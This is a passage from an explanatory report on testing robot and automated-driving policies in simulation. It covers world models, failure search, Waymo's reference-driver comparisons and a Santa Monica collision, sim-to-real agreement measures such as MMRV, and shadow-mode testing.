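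A second approach reconstructs a scene from real images. Gaussian splatting, one such technique, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. The result can look much more like the actual warehouse than a hand-built model does. But the photographs provide no data on surfaces the cameras didn't see, such as the back of a shelf, and views far from the original camera positions can become blurred or distorted. Shadows may stay where they were when somebody moves a lamp or box in the reconstructed scene. Images also don't reveal an object's mass or friction, so developers still have to add physics. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, cite PEGASUS, which combines Gaussian splatting with physics. They note that another system, Real-to-Sim Eval,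 handles soft objects but often relies on assumptions such as a tabletop set-up.

Learned world models use a neural network to predict the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's actions, without an explicit model of the scene. *Interactive World Simulator* first trains a network to compress each image into a small grid of numbers and rebuild the image from that grid, then trains a second network to predict the next grid. During a test, the policy receives a rebuilt image and chooses an action, the second network predicts the next grid, and the process repeats.

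Each prediction becomes part of the input for later ones, so small errors can accumulate. The researchers compared their world model with others on tasks such as sweeping a pile of objects. In the other models, the robot's arm drifted out of position, objects moved wrongly or fine details were lost over time. To make their model more stable, the researchers added small errors to its input during training, so that it learned to work with imperfect images. It ran for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card, making over 9,000 predictions in a row.

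A stable and realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. If nearly all the training recordings show successful grasps, the model has been trained on few examples of a gripper closing beside a mug and missing it. It may then show the mug rising with the gripper even when the grasp should have failed. The training objective does little to prevent this error, because it rewards images that resemble the real ones, and a mug left on the table changes only a small part of the picture.

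Such an error inflates the scores of weak policies most. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials and another in 50. If the world model turns half of all failures into successes, their scores become 90 and 75. The stronger policy still ranks first, but the gap has halved and the weaker policy looks usable. Recordings of failed attempts are therefore valuable for training the model and for checking whether it reproduces the failures. For a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Wang, Syed and colleagues generated 10,000 episodes of random interactions. These probably include many pushes that miss the block or send it the wrong way.

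### Questions that need a simulator

Some situations are too dangerous to stage or too rare to wait for. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway. A test team could wait years for this to happen on the road, and could not responsibly ask a driver to do it at full speed.

Simulation also lets testers change one factor and hold everything else fixed. The warehouse team could repeat one crossing with a walker who steps out 3 m, 2.5 m, 2 m and then 1.5 m in front of the robot. The light, the floor and the other walkers stay the same, including the random numbers that govern the walkers' movements. If version 4 of the route planner first collides at 2 m and version 5 only at 1.5 m, the difference comes from the planner. This control is hard to achieve on a test track. The experts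 in Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad's study reported that sensor drift, weather and terrain made logs inconsistent between experiments, and that they had too few runs per scenario for firm statistical conclusions.

Any question about what would have happened otherwise requires some kind of model, because the event happened only one way. Waymo re-simulated takeovers to answer one such question. Others are whether a different software version or a human driver would have avoided a crash.

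### Searching for failures

Even a fast simulator can't test every scenario. Six factors with ten possible values each give a million combinations, and most of them are uneventful. Testers therefore direct the search towards failures. A simple way is to run more of the situations they expect to be difficult. Another is an adaptive search, which measures how close each run came to a collision, changes the scenario slightly, keeps the changes that reduced the margin and repeats until the system fails.

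The share of runs that fail in such a search is a poor estimate of how often the system would fail in use. Suppose a walker steps out suddenly from behind a rack in one of every 1,000 crossings at the warehouse. A random sample of 1,000 simulated crossings would contain about one such event, so the team makes half of the crossings sudden step-outs. The robot collides in 50 of these 500 and in none of the 500 ordinary crossings. The collision rate across all runs is 5%, but it is this high only because the team made step-outs far more common than they are in the warehouse.

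The correction is importance sampling again, this time applied to situations instead of actions:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ fail(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, and fail(*x*) is 1 if the system failed in situation *x* and 0 otherwise. The probability of that situation is *p*(*x*) in real operation and *q*(*x*) in the test. A sudden step-out has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or one collision in 10,000 crossings.

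That figure is uncertain because the team has simulated too few ordinary crossings, although it has measured the risk in the rare, dangerous ones fairly well. Zero collisions in 500 ordinary crossings is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 0.6%. Since nearly all real crossings are ordinary, the true overall rate could be about 60 times the estimate.

The correction also requires both probabilities. Engineers have to estimate how often walkers really step out, perhaps from the night-shift recordings. An adaptive search chooses each new scenario based on earlier results, so its results can't be validly weighted unless the method tracks the probability of choosing each scenario. Without those probabilities, the output is a list of failures for engineers to fix, and 200 entries may be variants of a single fault. The list also biases comparisons between versions.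 If the search looked for weaknesses in version 4, version 5 may do better on those scenarios simply because it fails in different ones.

A search can also produce many false rejections, because no driver could have prevented some of the crashes it finds. Testers need some standard for which crashes a system could reasonably have avoided.

### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

In 2022, Waymo published a method that puts a modelled human driver through the same scenarios as its software. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues apply the method to conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent braking or swerving. The test therefore measures how well the software responds to other people's mistakes, but not how often the software causes a conflict itself.

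The scenarios come from Waymo's driving data, from human crashes in police databases and dashcam recordings, and from experts' knowledge of the places and conditions in which the cars operate. Waymo most often stages an event on a closed track, records it and reproduces it in simulation. Engineers can then change the positions or speeds of the other road users to make a collision harder to avoid. They do the same with hazardous moments from public roads. For events too dangerous or impractical to stage, they build the whole scenario artificially. After driving in San Francisco and Phoenix, for instance, the team added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

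Waymo runs all the tests for a new software release in simulation, including those that began on the track. The company says it can run thousands of scenarios in hours this way, compared with months or years on real roads. It deliberately makes the scenarios difficult, so the share that end in a collision doesn't measure how often its cars crash on real roads.

The modelled human, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), looks ahead throughout the conflict and is neither sleepy nor drunk. All real drivers sometimes look away, so no human population is as attentive as NIEON. The model is based on a response-time framework that Waymo (2022) introduced to model when an attentive driver reacts as a crash becomes imminent.

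Waymo sets the pass criterion by comparing its software with NIEON on collisions and the risk of serious injury. It reports that the software did as well as or better than NIEON overall. Software can match or beat NIEON overall and still fail in individual scenarios. In an imaginary set of 100 scenarios, the software might crash in 20 and NIEON in 30, yet NIEON might have avoided five of the software's crashes. An engineer would want to examine those five even though the software passed.

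In an earlier study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and tested its software and the NIEON human model in them. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on how it reconstructed the crashes and modelled the human driver.

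Waymo's simulation has changed since then. Its August 2026 account describes large-scale simulation in which traffic reacts to the tested car. The company introduced a learned world model for this purpose in February 2026. An automated "Critic" now looks for poor driving in recorded road miles and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo says that without a good critic, its software would risk being the judge of its own performance. Waymo builds both the driving software and the Critic, so an outsider would still want an independent check.

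The reference driver has changed too. In June, Waymo (2026) presented ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to assess how well its software avoids crashes. While NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, ReD also models which manoeuvre the person chooses, and it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

In the model described by Schumann and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo, the simulated driver estimates another car's distance and speed from how large it appears and how fast it seems to grow. The model then generates many possible paths for that car, at first favouring those that follow the rules of the road. If the other car does something that makes the driver's current plan look bad, a measure of surprise builds up from step to step. Once this measure crosses a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan,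 weighing progress, lane keeping, smoothness, safety margins and the severity of a possible collision. The model also includes the roughly 0.2 s it takes to move a foot between the pedals.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third situation, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model closely reproduced many of the human results. None of the three situations involved a pedestrian.

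### Would a human driver have hit the child harder?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety driver struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). The model was probably NIEON, since the journal had not yet accepted the paper on ReD, and did not do so until May.

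If true, the difference matters because impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

The claim is also physically plausible. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², a car needs about 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled human therefore starts to brake 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer with sensors all around the car could well react that much sooner than an attentive person.

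But "the same situation" means that the human approaches at 17 mph, on the same line, and starts to respond only once the child becomes a threat. A driver who had already slowed down would have had a very different result. If the child appears 8.8 m ahead, the human brakes one second later and the car again slows at 8 m/s², an approach at 17 mph reproduces Waymo's figure. These values are invented for illustration.

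| Human driver's approach speed | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | The car stops just short |

In this example, approaching 2 mph more slowly reduces the impact speed by about 6 mph, nearly as much as the 8 mph reduction that Waymo credits to its software. The calculation assumes the child is stationary, but she was moving quickly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, puts the contact near the car's front-right headlight. She had come from the queue of oncoming traffic on the car's left, so she had almost crossed its path, and a car that arrived a little later might have missed her completely.

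NIEON assumes a driver who never looks away from the conflict, whereas a real driver outside a school might have been looking for a parking space. Waymo's advantage over the average driver at the same approach speed could therefore be larger than the company claimed.

NTSB has established the basic sequence of events from video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked towards its front and crossed rapidly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, struck her and stopped almost immediately. In this account, NTSB does not give an impact speed or assess Waymo's figure of 14 mph. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

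At 17 mph, a car covers those 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but NTSB does not give the car's speed inside the slower zone, and a car can gain 2 mph within a few metres. Newton also says NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but NTSB's preliminary account does not include that finding.

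The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the car's approach. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, covers whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles close by. It also covers how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits. NHTSA later asked for all tests and simulations related to the incident, according to Waymo's reply.

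Waymo's comparison can't settle the question of caution because it has the human approach the scene just as the car did. To address that question, a simulation would have to start earlier, with a reference driver who sees the queue and the children and sets their speed in response. ReD could in principle represent such a driver, but it would first have to match how people drive when a child may be hidden behind a stopped car.

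## Checking whether a simulator's verdicts hold on real robots and vehicles

A model of a human driver is only useful as evidence if it matches real drivers, and the same goes for a simulator as a whole. The most direct check uses paired trials. Testers run the same policy from the same starting situation in simulation and on real hardware, then compare the results. They can look for three kinds of agreement:

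- The simulator may rank the policies in the same order as the real trials do. This is enough for deciding which of two versions to develop further.
- It may give the same success rates. A team needs this if, for example, the robot has to pick up at least 95% of the boxes.
- The policies may succeed and fail for the same reasons in both worlds. Engineers rely on this when they use a simulator to find and fix faults.

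If the success rates match, so does the ranking, but the robot may still behave quite differently in the two worlds.

### Measuring the agreement

To calculate the correlation coefficient *r* (Pearson correlation) for a set of policies, testers take each policy's real success rate *R* and its simulated success rate *S*:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. As the first section showed, *r* can be exactly 1 even when every simulated rate is 20 points too high.

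Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two more drawbacks of *r*. A simulator that ranks every policy correctly still gets a lower *r* if simulated and real success rates aren't linearly related. *r* also depends on how much the policies differ in performance. If they all succeed in about 60% of real trials, a few lucky or unlucky trials can change *r* a lot, whereas including one hopeless policy and one excellent one makes a high *r* easy to reach. Spearman's rank correlation avoids the first problem, but it treats swapping two nearly equal policies like swapping a good policy and a bad one.

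Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of policies *i* and *j*, the rank violation is

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator and the real trials disagree on whether *i* is worse than *j*, and 0 otherwise.

The MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all *N* policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Zero is the best value. Three imaginary policies show how it works:

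| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The simulator correctly puts A first but swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.1. The MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.067. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, each would have a violation of 0.2 and the MMRV would double to about 0.133. Spearman's correlation would be 0.5 in both cases.

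The MMRV doesn't measure whether the simulated success rates are accurate. In this example, simulated rates of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 would give a perfect score of 0. The MMRV also can't exceed the difference between the best and worst real rates. If all the real rates lie between 0.60 and 0.65, a completely reversed ranking gives at most 0.05, so a low value means little unless the reader also knows how widely the policies' real rates vary.

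### SIMPLER and what followed

Li and colleagues introduced the measure together with SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two real robots. They wanted a simulator realistic enough to rank policies, not an exact copy of a laboratory. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and robot to real images.

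On one of the robots, the researchers compared six policy checkpoints, which are versions saved during or at the end of training, on three tasks: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The average *r* was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. They also ranked the checkpoints by how far their actions differed from recorded ones, an open-loop score like those used in replay. That gave an *r* of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The six included one checkpoint from the beginning of training and one from the end, so they were probably easier to tell apart than the candidates a team usually has to choose between.

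Making only part of a scene realistic did not always help. In a drawer experiment with three policies, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual adjustments. It rose to 0.142 when the team added the real background and the real drawer texture but left the robot arm unchanged. When the team adjusted all three, it fell to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent appearance confused the policies.

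SIMPLER also gave some evidence about why policies fail. With tables in new plain colours, success fell by an average of 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation. With patterned tables, it fell by 25 points in reality and 24 in simulation. In simulation, Octo-Base was also much more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. When the researchers checked this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more.

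These results date from 2024 and did not hold for every later set of policies. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a newer study of five policies, with 1,115 trials on real robots, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real trials.

### Soft objects: how much do colour and physics matter?

SIMPLER's tasks mostly involved rigid objects. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, studied the harder case of objects that bend. Their simulator reconstructs the scene with Gaussian splatting and models each soft object as a mesh of small masses and springs. They fitted the springs to a video of a person handling the object.

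The team trained four types of policy on real demonstrations only, and tested several checkpoints of each. The robot had to pack a plush sloth into a small box, thread a rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block to a target position. Each checkpoint started from the same positions in simulation as on the real robot, with 20 for packing, 27 for threading and 16 for pushing.

To find out which parts of the simulator mattered, the researchers weakened one at a time. In one variant they left out the colour correction, so the images kept the colours recorded by the phone that scanned the scene instead of matching the robot's cameras. In another they gave all the springs in an object the same stiffness or, for the T-shaped block, which is rigid, changed the friction. They also tried IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, but could not get the plush toy to behave stably in it.

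| Simulator | Toy packing: *r* (MMRV) | Rope: *r* (MMRV) | T-block: *r* (MMRV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.17) | 0.92 (0.11) |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.35) |
| With weakened physics | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.10) |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.20) |

Physics mattered most for the toy, whose arms and legs have to fold into a tight box. For the block, colour made a very large difference, while the wrong friction hardly affected the ranking. A team could therefore spend months improving the physics when the problem is the images' colour, or the other way round.

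The IsaacLab result for the rope shows why one measure isn't enough. Its *r* of 0.24 is very poor, yet its MMRV is better than that of the version without colour correction. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly all policies did badly in IsaacLab, which left fewer pairs in the wrong order. By the formula above, a tie in the simulator counts only against the weaker of the two policies, so a simulator in which every policy fails receives only a small penalty.

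One policy for packing the toy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so a developer could have used the simulator to pick the better checkpoint. However, checkpoints of the same policy resemble each other, so a dozen of them provide less evidence than a dozen separately designed policies. The real-world success rates are also imprecise, since 10 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%.

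Zhang and colleagues also replayed commands recorded in real trials on the simulated arm. The policy no longer reacted to simulated images, so any difference from the real outcome came from the physics or from small errors in the starting position.

| Task | Success in both | Success only in simulation | Success only in reality | Failure in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy packing | 106 | 37 | 25 | 132 |
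| Rope | 276 | 28 | 24 | 77 |
| T-block | 63 | 1 | 17 | 111 |

Simulated and real outcomes matched in 79% of the trials with the toy, 87% with the rope and 91% with the block. A single simulator can be wrong in opposite directions on two tasks. This one somewhat overestimated success with the toy but underestimated it with the block, where 17 of the 80 real successes failed in simulation.

### A learned world model as the test environment

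Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in March 2026 for *Interactive World Simulator*, their network that predicts the next camera image. They trained four types of policy on real data and tested final and intermediate checkpoints on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, placing a mug on a plate, and sweeping a pile of objects into a tray. They ran each checkpoint from 20 starting positions per task, both in the simulator and in the real world.

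The reported correlations between scores in the world model and in reality were strong and positive on all four tasks. The policies scored slightly higher in the world model, except when pushing the block.

All 20 starting positions came from the range of situations on which the team had trained the world model, so the result is relevant to choosing between policies for a familiar table and familiar objects, but not to testing how they cope with new ones. Most of the scores also give credit for partial success, so agreement on them does not establish agreement on how often the robot finishes the job. A robot gets one point for grasping the mug and another for placing it. A policy that always grasps the mug but never places it would therefore have the same average as one that does both half the time and neither the other half. In the block task, the score is the best overlap with the target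 at any time during the run, even if the robot then pushes the block away.

Such checks are particularly important for learned models, which can show a failed grasp succeeding. Hickok cites research that found released world models often predicted success for attempts that had actually failed.

### When simulation is too easy

Two studies from autumn 2026 found large errors in opposite directions. Hickok's SO-101 Bench is a simulated test for the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120–150. The robot must put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction.

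Hickok compared five policies that had not trained on any real data from his set-up. Four were learned policies. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and left the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, one of the four learned policies. Each policy ran once from each of the same 45 object arrangements, both in simulation and on the real arm.

| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) | Difference in percentage points |
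|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 (84%) | 29 (64%) | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 (67%) | 24 (53%) | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 (56%) | 11 (24%) | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 (49%) | 8 (18%) | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 (24%) | 7 (16%) | 9 |

The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials, so the MMRV was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.169. This is a good result, but a perfect match depends partly on luck. If π0.5 had succeeded in two fewer real trials, it would have ranked below MolmoAct2. The MMRV would still have been under 0.01, because the two policies' real success rates were so close.

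The simulator was less reliable at estimating how much better one policy was than another. In simulation, π0.5 led MolmoAct2 by 24 points, but the real difference was 2 points. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation and by 29 in reality. In both cases, the simulated difference would have misled a team deciding whether a better policy justifies a more expensive computer.

For every policy, the simulated success rate was higher than the real one, by 9 to 31 points. Paired trials had the same outcome 56 to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. Hickok concludes that people should read the simulated rates as an upper bound on real performance.

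Hickok traces much of the difference to the plastic bin, which was far lighter in reality than in simulation. The arm easily pushed the real bin out of place, and a trial counts as a failure if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation to 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

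The real trials also took place in a room that was absent from the training data, while the simulated trials used the standard appearance, which the training data included. Some of the 9 to 31 points may therefore reflect the policies' trouble with an unfamiliar room rather than differences in physics. A tester could separate the two causes by simulating the new room or by running the real trials in the original one.

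In a separate experiment, Hickok looked at why the robot failed. He trained one version of an older policy, GR00T N1.6, on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in the setting it was trained in, on 906 matching tasks. With familiar objects, placement errors made up 69% of real failures and 62% of simulated ones. With new classes of object, the robot more often chose the wrong object or failed to grasp it, and these errors made up 74% of real failures and 93% of simulated ones.

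Agreement was much weaker on individual tasks. When both versions failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The two versions were trained differently and the objects were not in identical positions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the simulator. The experiment gives some support for using the simulator to learn which kinds of task are difficult, but little for using it to diagnose a particular failed attempt.

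### When simulation is too hard

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) from X Square Robot presents a simulated benchmark for several robots. The company matched the simulated arms to the real ones so that their movements agreed to within millimetres when given the same commands. It then trained one policy only on real demonstrations and ran it on eight tasks in a copy of the real test booth.

There was only one policy, so each point in the correlation is a task. A high *r* here means that the same tasks are difficult in simulation and in reality. It does not show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly, which is what benchmarks are usually for.

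On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket or pressing buttons in order, *r* was 0.96 for the success rate. When the company added three tasks that require precision, *r* fell to 0.74. The 0.84 in the report's summary is for a score that gives credit for partial progress. All these values are uncertain because there were so few tasks. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1 for the 0.96 and 0.07 to 0.95 for the 0.74.

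The individual tasks are more informative. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. When the simulated robot failed to place the glasses properly, their legs could fold. The policy had not encountered folded glasses in training and could not recover.

The success rates were much closer in the spoon-and-bowl task, but the simulated robot still behaved differently from the real one. The robot had to put a bowl in the middle of the table and a spoon in the bowl, and it succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in nearly every trial.

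A single weakness in the simulation could explain both results. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful movement works in only 15% of simulated attempts and that the attempts are independent. A robot allowed ten attempts then succeeds in 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of trials. If the first mistake spoils the task, as it can with the glasses, the success rate stays near 15%. Repeated attempts can therefore hide a serious error in the simulation that a shorter time limit or a more fragile object would expose.

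The company considers its simulator adequate for evaluating a real robot's performance. Results on the general tasks give some support for this, but a team using the simulator to check whether the policy could handle glasses would have rejected a policy that works most of the time. The simulator matched the arm's movements precisely, but this did not prevent the error, because simulating movement through the air accurately is a different problem from simulating contact with an object.

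Hickok's upper bound doesn't apply to X2Real, which may be partly because of where the policies trained. Hickok's policies trained in the simulator, while X Square Robot's trained on real hardware, and each group did better in the setting it had trained in. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policies in the soft-object and world-model studies also trained on real data but sometimes did slightly better in simulation. Without paired trials, a team can't safely tell whether its simulated success rates are too high or too low.

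### From the simulator to the test track

Testers often judge a driving test by whether it ends safely, which lets them count how many simulated verdicts hold on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with an automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs.

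They used a single scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then carries on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They then selected safe and unsafe simulated runs that represented different kinds of behaviour, and repeated them on the track with a dummy in place of the pedestrian.

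Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended with the car hitting the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. So three in eight warnings were false alarms, and about one in 15 safe verdicts was wrong. False alarms waste track time, but a wrong safe verdict is more serious because a team may never test that case again.

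The share of all dangerous cases that the simulator would catch also depends on the mix of cases, so it can't be calculated from the two percentages alone. Suppose the simulator gives 8 unsafe verdicts and 15 safe ones. At the rates above, five of the unsafe verdicts are correct and one of the safe ones is wrong, so the simulator catches five of six dangerous cases. If it gave 150 safe verdicts instead of 15, ten of them would be wrong, and it would catch only five of 15 dangerous cases.

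Some disagreement between simulation and track tests is unavoidable. The driving software did not behave identically every time, so even two simulations of the same case could differ, although by less than a simulation differed from a track run. A car that misses the pedestrian by a few centimetres in one run may hit them in the next. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating borderline cases both in simulation and on the track, then comparing the failure rates.

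The study is six years old and covers one car in one scenario, so its percentages are of little use for predicting how a current system would perform. Its method is still useful because it tests the simulator's verdicts directly. Comparing paths, as in the shuttle-bus experiment, is a less direct test. Similar paths make a simulated verdict more credible, but a half-metre difference that is harmless on an empty road can change the verdict when the vehicle is beside a cyclist.

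### What a team has to show for its own simulator

A team has to show that simulated and real results agree for the tasks, policies and measure in its own evaluation question. To compare how often versions 4 and 5 of its route planner collide, the warehouse team could stage the same aisle crossings in simulation and on the real robot, with soft dummies as walkers. If collisions in the real trials are too rare to compare, the team could compare the smallest distance to a dummy instead, but it would still need a reason to believe that these distances predict collisions.

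Good agreement in these trials would not justify using the simulator to test the gripper, where friction matters far more. It might not justify testing version 6 of the planner either, if that version reacts to details in the camera images that older versions ignored. The team should include policies as similar to each other as the ones it will have to choose between, define success the same way in simulation and in the real trials, and watch some of the successful runs as well as the failures. Anyone who read only the success rates would have thought the spoon case in X2Real was a minor discrepancy. Paired trials can also help correct a simulated success rate, but only for conditions similar to those of the trials.

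## Shadow operation: running the system live without giving it control

A paired trial requires letting the new policy control a real machine. Shadow operation avoids this risk by logging the policy's commands instead of sending them to the motors.

The simplest shadow test covers a single function. A carmaker might run a new lane-marking detector alongside the one in use and log where the new one places the lines. Cheng Wang, who developed such tests at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes them on his project page *Verification and validation* as testing functions or capabilities "in the background without intervention in the physical vehicle".

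A more ambitious test runs the complete driving software and compares its commands with those of the driver or system already in control. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) presents a framework that records the human driver's and the automated system's control commands separately. Within a set safety range, neither affects the other, and the driver can take control at any time. The framework uses differences in their behaviour to find problems in the automated system.

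A log of commands doesn't show where those commands would have led. To find out, testers can have a virtual vehicle carry them out in a model of the surroundings that the real vehicle's sensors keep up to date. The virtual car can drift out of its lane or brake too late while the real car drives on safely. The test is only partly closed-loop, as it is when a simulated car drives among recorded traffic, because the people and vehicles nearby respond only to the real car.

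### What live data adds to a recording

Recordings go out of date. A person detector may do well on last winter's logs but fail after the warehouse introduces reflective vests or a camera lens gets scratched. A shadow run uses live input, including conditions that nobody thought to record.

Shadow operation can also reveal timing problems. Suppose the robot's camera delivers an image every 100 ms, and a new detector needs 80 ms per image in an empty aisle but 140 ms when 20 people are in view. A replay that waits for the detector to finish each image will give good results, but on the robot the detector will fall behind in crowded aisles, where detection matters most. During shadow operation, however, the robot's computer has to run the old and new software at the same time. If the new detector gets only the leftover capacity, the test exaggerates its delays. If the team adds a second computer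 for the test, the delays may not appear until the detector moves to the robot's normal computer.

Teams also tend to keep the interesting parts of their logs, such as takeovers and near misses. These help a team find faults, but the team can't use them to estimate how often anything happens. In shadow operation, a team can count events over every hour of normal use. The driver or system in control still influences what those hours contain, since a driver who stays at home when it snows provides no data on snow.

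Replay is better than shadow operation for comparing two versions of a system. A version shadowed in August and one shadowed in December meet different light, weather and traffic, so to compare them fairly the team has to run both at once or record the input and replay it later.

### A virtual car in live traffic

The Darmstadt researchers call their virtual-vehicle method Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). According to *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a paper on finding scenarios for tests of urban driving, Wachenfeld and Winner proposed the concept, and Wang and Winner later worked it out in detail.

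Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, treats accidents as rare random events and concludes that developers cannot afford to prove an automated car's safety statistically by driving it on real roads before it is in mass use. Cars that people already drive could provide much of the missing exposure if the new software ran in the background.

Wang (2021) developed and implemented the method in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. A human or an older automated system drives the real car while the virtual car makes its own decisions.

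As soon as the two cars are in different places, the sensor data no longer fit the virtual one, because the sensors measure every distance from the real car. Wang therefore transforms the positions of the detected objects. In two dimensions, the standard calculation is

x′ = cos θ × (x − a) + sin θ × (y − b)

y′ = −sin θ × (x − a) + cos θ × (y − b)

Here *x* is an object's distance ahead of the real car and *y* is its distance to the left. The virtual car is at (*a*, *b*), measured the same way, and points θ degrees further left than the real car. *x*′ and *y*′ are the object's position measured from the virtual car.

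Suppose the real car detects a pedestrian 30 m ahead and 2 m to the right, and the virtual car is 4 m behind the real one and half a metre to its left. If both cars point the same way, the pedestrian is 34 m ahead of the virtual car and 2.5 m to its right. If the virtual car points 5 degrees further left, the pedestrian is 5.5 m to its right. A small difference in direction can change whether the pedestrian appears to be in the car's path.

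The further the cars drift apart, the less the scene makes sense for the virtual one, for the same reasons as in replay. Wang uses two parameters to deal with this. The lifetime sets how long a virtual car drives before the test discards it, and the birth cycle sets how often a new one starts. With a lifetime of four seconds and a birth cycle of one second, for example, four virtual cars are driving at any moment, each started one second after the last.

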